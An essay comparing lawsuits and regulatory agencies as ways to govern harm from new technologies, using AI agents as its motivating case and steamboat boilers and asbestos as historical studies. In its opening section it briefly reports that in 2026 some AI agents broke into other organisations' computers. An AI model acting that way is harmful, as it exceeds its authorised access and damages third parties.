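# Courts or agencies first: who should govern harm done by autonomous AI

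## How courts and agencies control a new danger

Governments have two main ways to control a new technology that injures people. Courts act after the harm, when an injured person sues the company that caused it. The judgment, or the fear of one, pushes that company and its rivals to take more care. Agencies, which are government bodies with power under a statute to make and enforce rules in one field, can act earlier by telling companies what they must do before they sell or operate anything. Most countries use both for most dangers. The lasting dispute is over which should lead while a technology is young, when few people outside the industry understand it and nobody knows how many people it has harmed.

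The dispute has returned with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code or buying goods, with little human direction. In 2026 some of these agents broke into other organisations' computers. Either the developer, the company that builds the AI model, or the deployer, the company or person that puts the agent to work, might be held responsible for the damage. Much of the evidence on how to govern agents comes from older machines. Most of it is from the United States, because Americans have often tried both courts and agencies. The European Union is the main example of a government that wrote rules for AI in advance.

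### What happens in a lawsuit

Suppose a new kind of electric heater tips over and sets fire to a flat. The tenant has probably suffered a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money or a court order. A tort action belongs to private law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains, so the tenant starts it herself and doesn't need a prosecutor. She is the plaintiff and the heater's maker is the defendant.

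A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has power to hear the matter and asks for a remedy, according to *Civil Cases*, a guide from the federal judiciary (U.S. Courts). The standard of liability determines what she must then prove. Under negligence, the AI's maker pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that courts usually treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of such a failure. Under strict liability, the maker pays no matter how careful it was. American judges apply that rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, which they rarely expand.

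Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by a defective product. In the version in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, the tenant must show that a commercial seller sold the heater, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury. She need not show carelessness. The test varies by state, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe the doctrine as strict in some respects and close to negligence in others.

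The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. For a new technology this can matter more than the verdict, because the maker's test reports and complaint files may hold the only good evidence of the danger. Many cases stop after discovery. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that the vast majority of viable tort claims end in settlement. The defendant pays, the plaintiff drops the claim, and no judge rules on whether the heater was defective, so if the terms are confidential, the next buyer learns nothing from the case.

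In the few cases that reach trial, a jury usually decides what happened. The court can then award damages, which are money for the loss and sometimes an extra sum as punishment. It can also grant an injunction, which U.S. Courts describes as an order to do or refrain from a specific act. Because an injunction governs future conduct, it is a court's closest equivalent to an agency's rule, though a single tenant will seldom win one that covers every heater on the market.

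A verdict binds only the parties, but an appeal court's reasoning sets a precedent that the courts below it must follow in later cases. Courts in other states do not have to follow it, so a legal question about a new product can have conflicting answers across the country, or no answer for years. Legislatures can change judge-made rules by statute. Congress can also displace state law altogether, including lawsuits brought under it, which lawyers call pre-emption.

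### What an agency does

The agency route begins with a statute that names a danger, creates an agency or picks an existing one, and sets the limits of its power. The agency then fills in the detail through rulemaking, in which it proposes a binding rule, takes public comments and issues a final version. According to the lawyer Matthew Scherer, American federal agencies must also analyze the rule's effects and win approval from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews draft rules. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Scherer warned that a product may do its damage, or go out of date, before the rule takes effect.

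For the heater, the rule might require a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over. The agency can enforce such a rule in several ways. The strictest is pre-approval, under which no company may sell or use the product until the agency has licensed or certified it. In other cases, companies can sell without approval and inspectors check afterwards. If a dangerous model has already reached people's homes, the agency may seek a recall, in which the maker repairs, replaces or refunds it. The agency may also fine a maker that broke the rule, but the fine normally goes to the public treasury. The Congressional Research Service lists compensation first among the purposes of tort law, ahead of deterrence and punishment. Agencies mostly don't compensate victims, so the tenant with the burnt flat still needs a lawsuit or an insurer.

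A company that objects to a rule can ask for judicial review, in which a court decides whether to strike the rule down. Judges consider whether the statute gave the agency the power to make the rule, whether the agency followed the required procedure and whether it gave adequate reasons. They do not write a replacement rule. Courts thus have the final say on both agency rules and claims for harm, and a company with good lawyers can use them to delay a rule as well as to fight a claim.

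A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. The office has public money and investigators, as an agency does, but it has to persuade a judge, as a private plaintiff does. One of its tools is a claim of public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a river. The claim suits harm spread so thinly over so many people that no single victim would think a lawsuit worthwhile.

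### Shavell's account of when each works better

Steven Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics, gave the classic analysis of the choice between courts and agencies in two papers published in 1984. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) identifies four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer may escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

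People who create a danger usually know more about it than officials do, which favours lawsuits over regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. He knows far more about that tree than any official could. People who expect to pay for the harm they cause will use what they know, and take more care where the danger is greater. An official who cannot see each firm's circumstances has to write one standard for all of them. Shavell showed that the best single standard is the one that would suit a firm of average danger, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. But an agency may well know more than the firm when the question takes specialist training, such as the medical and epidemiological training needed to judge whether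 a chemical causes cancer.

The case for regulation is stronger when an injurer can't pay for the harm it causes or is likely to escape a suit. A defendant with too little money to pay for the harm it caused is called judgment-proof, and damages it can never pay will not deter it. Shavell's examples are hotel fires, explosions and dam collapses, where the loss can easily exceed everything the owner has. A firm may also never be sued, because the harm can be hard to trace to it. A lung cancer, for example, may have come from the workplace, from X-rays or from neither, and it may appear decades after the exposure.

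Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, *h* the harm if the accident happens, *q* the chance that someone then sues, and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The firm instead minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, because it pays only if someone sues and can never pay more than it owns. A precaution that lowers the probability of an accident by some amount therefore saves society that amount times *h*, but saves the firm that amount times *q · min(h, y)*.

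A firm with assets of $200 million might have a product that could do $2 billion of harm. Suppose a precaution would cut the probability of the accident by one percentage point, and the firm would have a 50% chance of being sued if the accident happened. The precaution's expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $1 million, to the firm and 0.01 × $2 billion, or $20 million, to society. If it costs $5 million, a firm that considers only its own money will skip it, even though its benefit to society is four times its cost.

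Most of the trouble in this case comes from the firm's limited assets. Even if a lawsuit were certain, the precaution would be worth only $2 million to the firm. If the chance of suit stayed at one half but the firm had $2 billion in assets, the precaution would be worth $10 million to it, and it would buy the precaution without any rule. An agency could get the same result from the poorer firm by requiring the precaution, if its officials knew the precaution was worthwhile and could check that the firm had taken it.

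Shavell found that regulation and liability can work better together than either does alone. He worked an example with many firms, each of which would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident. When every firm had $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, liability alone did better than the best uniform standard, which required every firm to spend $86.12 on care. When assets fell to $60,000 and the chance of suit to 50 per cent, the standard did better than liability. In the first case, though, combining liability with a lower standard of $70 did better than either alone. The lower standard affected only firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because fear of lawsuits led the rest to spend more than it required. On this account, regulation should often set a minimum level of care. Shavell noted that American law broadly treats it this way, since a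 company that obeys the regulations is not generally immune from suit.

He left administrative costs out of the model but counted them in favour of liability. If careful firms cause no accidents, the courts have nothing to do, whereas an agency must inspect careful and careless firms alike. Liability's cost advantage shrinks as injuries multiply, because every claim needs its own lawyers and experts.

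The model has gaps that matter for a new technology. It adds up total costs regardless of who bears them, so it treats a victim who never gets paid the same as one who does. In its basic form it also assumes that firms know how dangerous they are. Shavell relaxed that assumption in an extension and found that the case for regulation is stronger when officials know of a danger that firms underestimate. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a worse version of the problem, in which the companies most eager to release an AI model tend to be the ones that judge it safest, rightly or wrongly. The threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a company that does not expect an accident. Negligence law may even discourage a company from looking for dangers, because its own records could later help a plaintiff.

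### Scherer's comparison for AI

Scherer asked whether legislatures, agencies or courts should govern AI. He thought no virtue was exclusive to any one of them, and that money buys influence in all three, through lobbyists in legislatures and agencies and through better-funded legal teams in court.

Scherer thinks legislatures should settle questions of value, such as how much risk the public should accept and whether machines should ever take over certain military or police decisions, because elected members have the best claim to answer them. But legislators know little about the technology, and they learn what they do know largely from lobbyists and committee hearings. Scherer would therefore have them set the aims and leave the technical content to an agency, whose specialists can work on one problem all year, start their own investigations and act before anyone gets hurt.

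Scherer thought courts were good at finding out what happened in one accident and dividing the blame among several companies, but poor at judging a whole technology. The evidence in a trial concerns the feature that did the damage, and the many people the product helped never appear. Plaintiffs' lawyers pick cases for the likely payout, and those are not necessarily the cases that involve the greatest danger. Each side also hires its own experts, and he thought a party with enough money could find a qualified person to support nearly any position.

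Scherer doubted the agencies' advantage too. While a technology is new, he wrote, the researchers who build it may be the only people able to assess it, and private companies can outbid the government for them. Specialists in one generation of AI may also misjudge the next. He thought ordinary tort law might be enough if AI kept advancing gradually, but that faster progress would expose its slowness. In the decade since, AI's progress has been closer to the faster case.

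His proposal uses both an agency and the courts. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Someone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence, and if the companies responsible were insolvent, a public fund would make up the shortfall. Companies behind an uncertified system would face strict liability, and the victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them, leaving the companies to divide it among themselves.

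Strict liability makes it easier for a victim to win, but it doesn't increase what the defendant can pay. By Shavell's arithmetic, the $200 million firm above would still gain at most $2 million from its $5 million precaution, and it could skip certification as well. The scheme therefore depends on AI coming from companies with a great deal to lose. Scherer expected that, and he was largely right about the most powerful models. Van der Merwe and colleagues described the leading developers in 2024 as a handful of companies. But almost anyone can deploy an agent, including people and firms with little to lose.

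If forced to choose, Van der Merwe and colleagues would take regulation over tort law, partly because a lawsuit cannot make a company fear losing more than it is worth. They still want lawsuits as a stopgap until rules exist and as a supplement afterwards, because courts can judge case by case whether precautions were adequate, while regulators struggle to keep up.

### Four yardsticks

Four measures make it possible to compare the routes across technologies as different as boilers and software: speed, expertise, consistency and capture.

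Speed is the number of years from recognised harm to a binding safeguard. Harm counts as recognised when the danger becomes public knowledge through accident reports, medical findings or an official inquiry, rather than at the first injury, whose cause may not have been understood at the time. A safeguard is binding when companies must obey it, as with a rule in force, an injunction or a court-enforceable settlement. Voluntary promises do not count, nor do damages awards that leave the product unchanged. Both routes can be slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that a tort claim often takes several years, and sometimes decades, to go from filing to final judgment. An agency must complete every stage of rulemaking and then, quite possibly, face judicial review.

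Expertise is decision-makers' ability to tell a useful precaution from a useless one. It is best judged by what information they could compel companies to provide, whether they had anyone who could interpret it, and how well their decision held up once more was known about the danger. Formal qualifications are a poor guide to it. Discovery can give a jury better documents than an agency has ever seen, but the jury may still fail to understand them.

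Consistency means that like cases come out alike. We can judge it by holding the conduct fixed and varying something that shouldn't matter, such as the state, the jury, the year or the size of the company. Inconsistency is easy to find in the courts because each of the fifty states has its own tort law. In agencies it tends to show up over time, when a new administration stops enforcing an old rule. A consistent rule can still be a bad one, as with Shavell's uniform standard, which treats every firm alike but is wrong for nearly all of them.

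Capture happens when a regulator or a legal process comes to serve the industry it should restrain. It is the hardest of the four to judge, because a rule that companies like may also be a good rule. Stronger signs of capture are a safeguard that officials weakened after lobbying and without new evidence, a text the industry drafted, or staff who regularly move between the agency and the firms it oversees. Courts are harder to capture, van der Merwe and colleagues argue, because there are so many of them in so many states. But companies can outspend plaintiffs, settle the most damaging cases in private, and lobby legislatures to limit the right to sue, as American industries have done for decades under the name of tort reform.

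## Steamboat boilers: lawsuits failed and the first federal safety inspectors followed

Americans first had to choose between courts and an agency to govern a dangerous machine when steamboat boilers began to burst. The boilers were long iron cylinders in which a fire heated river water to make steam for the paddle wheels. One explosion could kill dozens of people. The first major explosion came in 1816, aboard the *Washington*, according to *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw 2008). By 1848 explosions had killed about 3,270 people, according to an estimate by the historian Louis Hunter cited in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi 1994).

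### Why negligence suits deterred little

Until 1838 the main legal check on steamboat owners was the ordinary negligence suit. The victim's family had to show that the owner or crew had been careless, but the engineer tending the boiler stood close to it and might not live to testify. A newspaper account of the *Glencoe* explosion, which a journal printed beside *Explosion of the Steamboat Mary Kingsland*, reported what a dying assistant engineer had said about the cause. Some states may not have let heirs sue over a death.

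Many owners also had little money. In 1830 groups of two to four people owned 57 per cent of western steamboats, and an explosion might have destroyed their most valuable possession. Langlois and colleagues list owners' poverty and attitudes to lawsuits at the time among the reasons few people sued. Defendants who cannot pay and victims who do not sue are two of the conditions in which Shavell expected liability to fail.

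No one knew why boilers burst. Many people blamed careless crews until the *New Haven* exploded in 1830, which neither negligence nor any other theory of the time could explain. A jury could hardly say what reasonable care required when scientists disagreed about the cause, and an owner who feared a lawsuit had no reliable way to avoid one.

Cities and states tried to make their own rules. Philadelphia held an inquiry in 1817 and sent its recommendations to the state legislature, which ignored them, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Alabama required inspections from 1826, and Louisiana and Kentucky passed laws in the 1830s. But most boats crossed state lines, and in 1847 a federal court refused to apply Louisiana's rules to a boat whose route from New Orleans to Pittsburgh ran through the waters of ten states.

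### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then agreed to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for science and the mechanical arts. Historians generally consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, led the work on a proposed budget of $1,500. Between 1831 and 1836 his committee examined the rival theories of why boilers exploded and blew up test boilers in a quarry outside the city.

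The committee found that water in a hot boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, contrary to a popular theory that boilers burst because the hydrogen exploded. In its experiments, injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and injecting more lowered it further, although another theory held that the water would flash into vapour and raise the pressure. The committee also showed that a boiler could burst violently with no sudden rise in pressure, so the strength of the iron mattered as much as the force of the steam.

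The main danger on the rivers was low water in the boilers. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the fires kept burning. The water level then fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Boatmen knew that low water and explosions went together but not why.

Bache sent Congress a draft bill with twenty sections. It set a minimum thickness for boiler plate, restricted the metals builders could use, and required a hydrostatic test at three times the normal working pressure. For this test, the inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps up the pressure, so that a weak boiler leaks or splits without a steam explosion. The Institute published its report in its own journal but printed only 500 separate copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

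### The 1838 Act

Congress acted after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed 151 people, but it ignored nearly all of Bache's technical advice. Its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, approved that July, required every steamboat owner to get a new licence. To get one, the owner asked a federal district judge to appoint a skilled person with no stake in making engines or boilers. That person inspected the hull once a year and the boilers every six months, and certified whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The owner paid him five dollars for each inspection. An owner who ran a boat without a licence faced a $500 fine, half of which went to the informer.

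Congress also required owners to hire experienced engineers, and it required the master to open the safety valve, which lets out steam, whenever the boat stopped. Anyone on board whose negligence caused a death was guilty of manslaughter and could be sentenced to ten years' hard labour.

One provision made the explosion "full prima facie evidence" of negligence in any suit over a burst boiler. The victim no longer had to explain what had gone wrong, and the owner lost unless he could prove that neither he nor his crew had been careless.

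Mashaw summarises the Commissioner of Patents' 1848 report on the results. Judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the inspectors they appointed. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers, so a captain could pick an inspector who knew nothing about whatever was wrong with his boat. He could also look for a lenient one along his route, since inspectors competed for the five-dollar fee. The Act set no test, so even an honest inspector could only look at the boiler, which was nearly useless.

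The criminal penalties did no better. Prosecutors brought eighteen federal cases in the first ten years and won nine convictions, but the government later remitted some or all of the penalty in six of those nine. Juries were unwilling to treat careless engineers as killers. The safety valve rule may itself have caused explosions, because opening the valve by hand could set one off in some conditions.

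The presumption of negligence helped plaintiffs when witnesses had died or the cause was disputed, but it did not help them collect from owners who could not pay, and people still brought few suits. The Commissioner had heard that the rule was driving respectable owners out of the business and leaving it in "hands less responsible". That was possible even with few suits, since a strict rule frightens owners with property far more than owners with none. He still wanted Congress to rely on insurers' requirements and tougher liability, including a right for heirs to sue and personal liability for shareholders.

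### The 1852 Act

Congress chose inspectors instead. Seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. That toll may be too high, because the rates reported by Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths in all of 1852 on the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened.

The new law set numerical standards where the old one had relied on opinion. The U.S. Congress limited a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron, to 110 pounds of pressure per square inch, and had inspectors rate other high-pressure boilers by their strength relative to that one. Each year the inspectors had to test every high-pressure boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. This was half the test pressure that the Franklin Institute had recommended, and Mashaw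 found no scientific reason for the reduction. Manufacturers had to stamp boiler iron with its quality, and pumps had to keep the water at least four inches above the flues, the tubes that carried hot gas through the boiler, whether or not the boat was moving. Inspectors could also put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. Anyone who deliberately overloaded a valve risked a $200 fine and 18 months in prison.

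In each of the main ports, one inspector of hulls and one of boilers examined passenger boats and licensed engineers and pilots for a year at a time. They could summon witnesses and revoke a licence for negligence. Nine supervising inspectors, whom the President appointed for their knowledge of steam navigation, heard appeals, made rules for the local inspectors, and wrote the rules for how boats passed each other.

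Several provisions answered the complaints about the 1838 Act. Inspectors drew salaries, and any who took private payment lost their jobs. An owner whose boat had failed could not try another board until he had fixed the defects. Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost of inspections, but the statute charged owners $20 to $35 a year, which now went to the Treasury. They also say that Congress dropped the presumption of negligence at the owners' urging, but the statute did not expressly repeal it. It made owners liable for harm caused by breaking the safety rules or by known defects, and repealed any inconsistent parts of earlier laws.

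The supervising inspectors issued their first rules before the Act took full effect, and within months local inspectors in Cincinnati had suspended pilots for failing to sound bells and whistles in fog. Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* reported with contempt that captains, pilots and engineers had petitioned against the law. By late 1853, however, the inspectors claimed that many of their old opponents had become friends. In 1856 the service inspected 1,122 steamers.

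Some of that friendship may have been regulatory capture. Mark Twain, who had been a river pilot, wrote that a new pilot needed the signatures of two licensed pilots, so once the pilots' association enrolled every licensed pilot, it could stop anyone else from entering the trade. But the inspectors could also resist interested parties. When the inventor of a "patent safety guard" got the Treasury to press his case, they tested his claims and reported that the device would not work.

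### How much of the fall in deaths the inspectors explain

The inspectors reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. This comparison overstates the fall because the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s counted nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If newspapers exaggerated as much before 1852, deaths fell by closer to 60 per cent than 80.

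Traffic also has to enter the comparison. On the western rivers, person-miles (one passenger or crew member carried one mile) grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852. Averages of the yearly rates in Langlois and colleagues for those rivers give this picture:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1828–32 | 33 | 326 |
| 1833–37 | 23 | 221 |
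| 1838–42 | 13 | 163 |
| 1843–47 | 10 | 73 |
| 1848–52 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–57 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 2.2 | 42 |

About four-fifths of the fall in the explosion rate after 1828–32 happened before the inspectors arrived. Mechanics gradually improved their machinery, and boats passed into the hands of fewer owners, who had more reason to supervise their crews. Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect from the 1838 Act after allowing for the existing trend, so it probably contributed little.

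They did find a sharp drop after 1852. They projected the earlier trend forward to estimate how many explosions there would have been without the Act. Their projection for 1853–60 averages about 6.4 per billion person-miles, and the actual figure was about 2.4. The rate had been 8.2 in the five years before, so the old trend accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the fall and the break after 1852 for the other 70. The projected rate was more than four times the actual one in 1853 but less than twice as high by 1860, which suggests that the Act partly brought forward improvements that were already on their way.

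Inspection doesn't account for all of that 70 per cent. Around 1850 boats were adopting glass water gauges and the "doctor pump", which fed the boiler while the boat stood still. In 1849 the government also printed 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings. Langlois and colleagues looked for a similar break in 1848 and 1850 and found none. They think the compulsory water tests were especially important, yet they suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. That is hard to reconcile with their own figures, since most of the early improvement came before the findings had reached the rivers.

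A sceptical review of Mashaw in the Claremont Review of Books goes further and credits technology and research rather than inspectors, arguing that owners had every reason to keep their customers alive. But it describes an inspection service that dealt only with boilers and ignored operators' training, whereas the 1852 Act also covered hulls, lifeboats and fire pumps and required engineers to prove their knowledge and experience.

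The historian John G. Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" is the best-known account. Burke argued that the explosions ended Americans' trust that owners' self-interest would protect the public, and overcame their doubts about federal power over private business. Later work supports him on the failure of the 1838 Act and the importance of the 1852 one, but gives less support to the rest of his account. Travel had been getting safer per mile for years before the inspectors arrived, and Mashaw found little sign of a constitutional struggle. Burke cited a Treasury report for the claim that owners denied the government's right to interfere, but Mashaw read the report and found only that they had been uncooperative. Mashaw blames the delay on Congress, which waited for spectacular disasters and took sixteen years to adopt even part of what Bache had proposed. France had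 had more sophisticated boiler rules since 1823.

Inspection didn't end the disasters. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than six times the passengers it was meant to carry, killing between 1,500 and more than 1,800 people, according to *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history* (Budimir, 2025). In 1871 Congress rewrote the steamboat laws and put a single supervising inspector general in charge of the inspection service.

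### Boilers on land

Congress did not regulate factory boilers. Scientific American's *Pratt's Steam Boiler Explosion* called for inspectors in every city and complained that coroners' juries never found anyone to blame. In Britain, engineers and factory owners formed the Manchester Steam Users' Association in 1855 to encourage voluntary inspection, but few firms joined, according to History Skills' *The dangers and disasters of early steam technology*.

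Insurers did much of the inspecting instead. In Britain, Edward Marten, chief engineer of the Midland Steam Boiler Inspection and Assurance Company, published his *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* in 1872 so that other boiler users could learn from them. The main American firm, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, was founded in 1866 and sold inspection and insurance together. The inspectors of 1838, who received a five-dollar fee, lost nothing when a boiler they had passed exploded. An insurer has to pay for the damage, so it has good reason to hire competent inspectors.

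But private inspection protected only people near boilers whose owners had bought a policy, and insurers could refuse to cover a risk they didn't understand. By 1842 they had stopped insuring steamboats against boiler explosions. After 1852 the supervising inspectors reported that insurance companies were much more willing to insure boats that had passed the federal inspection.

Binding rules for most land boilers came more than sixty years after Congress set pressure limits for passenger steamboats. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state issued detailed boiler rules within a few years. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed a model code in 1914. Engineers wrote the code and insurers' inspectors helped apply it, but it was compulsory only where a state or city adopted it.

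## Asbestos and tobacco: two industries governed mainly by lawsuits

Congress put federal inspectors on steamboats thirty-six years after the first major boiler explosion. Asbestos and cigarettes killed far more people, but their makers went much longer without an effective federal regulator. Sick workers and smokers sued them instead, and later the states that had paid for smokers' medical care did too. The suits uncovered facts that no agency had found and eventually changed both industries. But they took decades, and lawyers on both sides took much of the money.

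### What the asbestos makers knew

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and manufacturers used it in pipe insulation, cement, roofing and car brakes. Workers who breathe the dust can get asbestosis, lung scarring that can be fatal. They can also get lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Symptoms take about 40 years to appear, according to *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a study by the RAND Institute for Civil Justice.

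In *Unreasonable Risk*, Rothschild (2023) dates the first American evidence of extra cancers among asbestos workers to the 1930s and the scientific consensus to the 1960s. Her low estimate of American asbestos deaths in the twentieth century is about 300,000. British government investigators had documented asbestosis among textile workers by 1930, and Britain issued dust rules for asbestos factories in 1931.

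American manufacturers knew of the British research and tried to keep it quiet. In 1935 an editor at the trade magazine *Asbestos* wrote to ask Sumner Simpson, president of the brake-lining maker Raybestos, for permission to print an article on asbestosis. She reminded him that he had always asked the magazine to publish nothing on the subject. Simpson then wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos company, that "the less said about asbestos the better off" they would be. A 1978 article republished by Common Dreams (2024) quotes both letters.

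The companies also paid for research at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. Keasbey & Mattison (1948), another manufacturer, thanked Brown in a confidential letter for his comments and a copy of the laboratory's report on its dust experiments. By itself, the letter proves only that rival firms shared an unpublished report. The version published in 1951 left out the tumours the laboratory had found in mice.

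### Borel v. Fibreboard

Workers' compensation laws generally stopped employees from suing their employers, so a sick worker who wanted full damages had to sue the company that made the product. Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker who had handled asbestos for thirty-three years, sued its manufacturers in 1969. He died before the trial, and his widow carried on the case. The jury found most of the manufacturers negligent, but it also found that Borel had been careless of his own safety. Under Texas law at the time, that barred his negligence claim but not his strict liability claim, on which the family won about $79,000.

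In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and its neighbours, upheld the verdict. It reasoned that a product made exactly as intended can still be defective if nobody warned the user about it. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, so they had to test their products and keep up with the medical literature. They also had to warn the workers themselves. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), the companies had not tested for harm and had ignored research public for more than 30 years.

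Borel's lawyers therefore won largely on published science. Later in the 1970s, discovery in other cases uncovered the Simpson letters, which forty years of factory visits and public-health research had not brought to light. Plaintiffs, who had mostly argued that the makers should have known of the danger, could now argue that the makers had known and hidden it, which supports punitive damages.

### Where the $70 billion went

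More than 20,000 people had sued over asbestos by the early 1980s, and about 730,000 by the end of 2002. RAND compiled these totals from confidential company and insurer data because no national register of claims exists. It estimated that defendants and insurers spent about $70 billion in total, including $21 billion on their own legal costs. The remaining $49 billion went to claimants, who spent $19 billion of it on lawyers and other expenses. They kept about $30 billion, or 42 per cent of the total, an average of roughly $41,000 each.

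That share hardly improved as courts gained experience. An earlier RAND study had put it at 37 cents of each dollar in 1983, according to EHS Today's *Cost of Asbestos Claims Now Tops $54 Billion*. One reason may be that courts had to keep deciding the same questions. In 1981 a federal trial judge in Texas tried to prevent this by ruling that later plaintiffs could rely on what *Borel* had settled, according to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation*. The Fifth Circuit reversed him, partly because other juries had since found for the manufacturers. Two insulation workers with the same illness could therefore get opposite answers on whether the same product was dangerous.

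By the late 1990s more than 90 per cent of new claims each year were for conditions other than cancer, and RAND thought most of those claimants were not yet impaired. Many had scarring that showed on an X-ray but did not limit their daily lives. They could not safely wait to sue, because the time limit might run out. Some judges set up deferred dockets, which let these people file a claim and then do nothing until their disease got worse. Others combined hundreds or thousands of claims into one trial, in which a few representative cases decided the main issues for everybody. RAND concluded that in asbestos litigation "individualized justice is a myth". Most cases never reached trial, and companies settled them in bulk, at a flat fee or according to a table that set a payment for each disease.

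### Bankruptcies and the failed global settlements

Manville, formerly Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the asbestos claims it expected. Its reorganisation created a trust to pay victims, but the trust ran short of money and cut payments to 10 per cent of a claim's agreed value in 1995 and to 5 per cent in 2001. By mid-2004 at least 73 companies with substantial asbestos claims had filed for bankruptcy, 36 of them since 2000. Shavell's analysis of judgment-proof defendants, which cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, thus applied across a whole industry.

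In the early 1990s about twenty large asbestos defendants agreed with leading plaintiffs' lawyers to pay the claims those lawyers already had. They also negotiated a class action settlement that would fix payments for everyone who might sue them later. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) the Supreme Court rejected the class settlement. It held that one class could not properly represent both people who were already ill, who wanted large payments immediately, and people who had only been exposed, who needed a fund that would last and keep up with inflation. In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999) it rejected a similar settlement, partly because nobody had shown independently that the company's money was as limited as the deal assumed. In both decisions the Court invited Congress to set up a compensation scheme, but Congress never did.

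After the settlements failed, claims surged, more of the original defendants went bankrupt, and lawyers turned to companies less directly involved in the harm. EHS Today puts the first wave of defendants at about 300 firms, and by 2002 plaintiffs had named at least 8,400, in nearly every American industry. That weakened deterrence, because a manager whose firm pays for exposure it barely contributed to has little reason to think more care would have saved it money. The bankruptcy law also gave claimants' lawyers a reason to sign up as many people as possible, since a reorganisation plan needed the support of 75 per cent of current claimants.

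### Asbestos rules, and the ban that took 45 years

Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970. The next year OSHA set the first general federal limit on asbestos in workplace air, at 12 fibres per cubic centimetre, and it lowered the limit in stages to 0.1 by 1994. Both regulation and litigation were slow. The first binding limit came about forty years after doctors had recognised the disease, and *Borel* came two years after that. American use of asbestos peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 and had dropped by more than 90 per cent by 1990. The limits and the lawsuits probably both contributed, but they arrived so close together that it is hard to say how much each did.

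The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further, using the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let it restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". It began work on asbestos in 1979 and, after ten years, more than a hundred studies and a 45,000-page record, banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives by 2000, depending on the method, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

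Manufacturers challenged the rule, and in the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the same court that had decided *Borel* struck most of it down. The Act required the "least burdensome" rule that would deal with the risk, but the EPA had compared a total ban only with doing nothing more. It had not worked out what warning labels or stricter workplace limits would achieve. Nor had it properly considered the dangers of substitutes, including replacement brakes that might stop cars less well. The judges also looked at each product separately, where the average concealed some very poor bargains:

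| Product banned | Lives saved by 2000 | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved, at a much lower cost. The judges said they would have been tempted to uphold that part if cost had been the only dispute.

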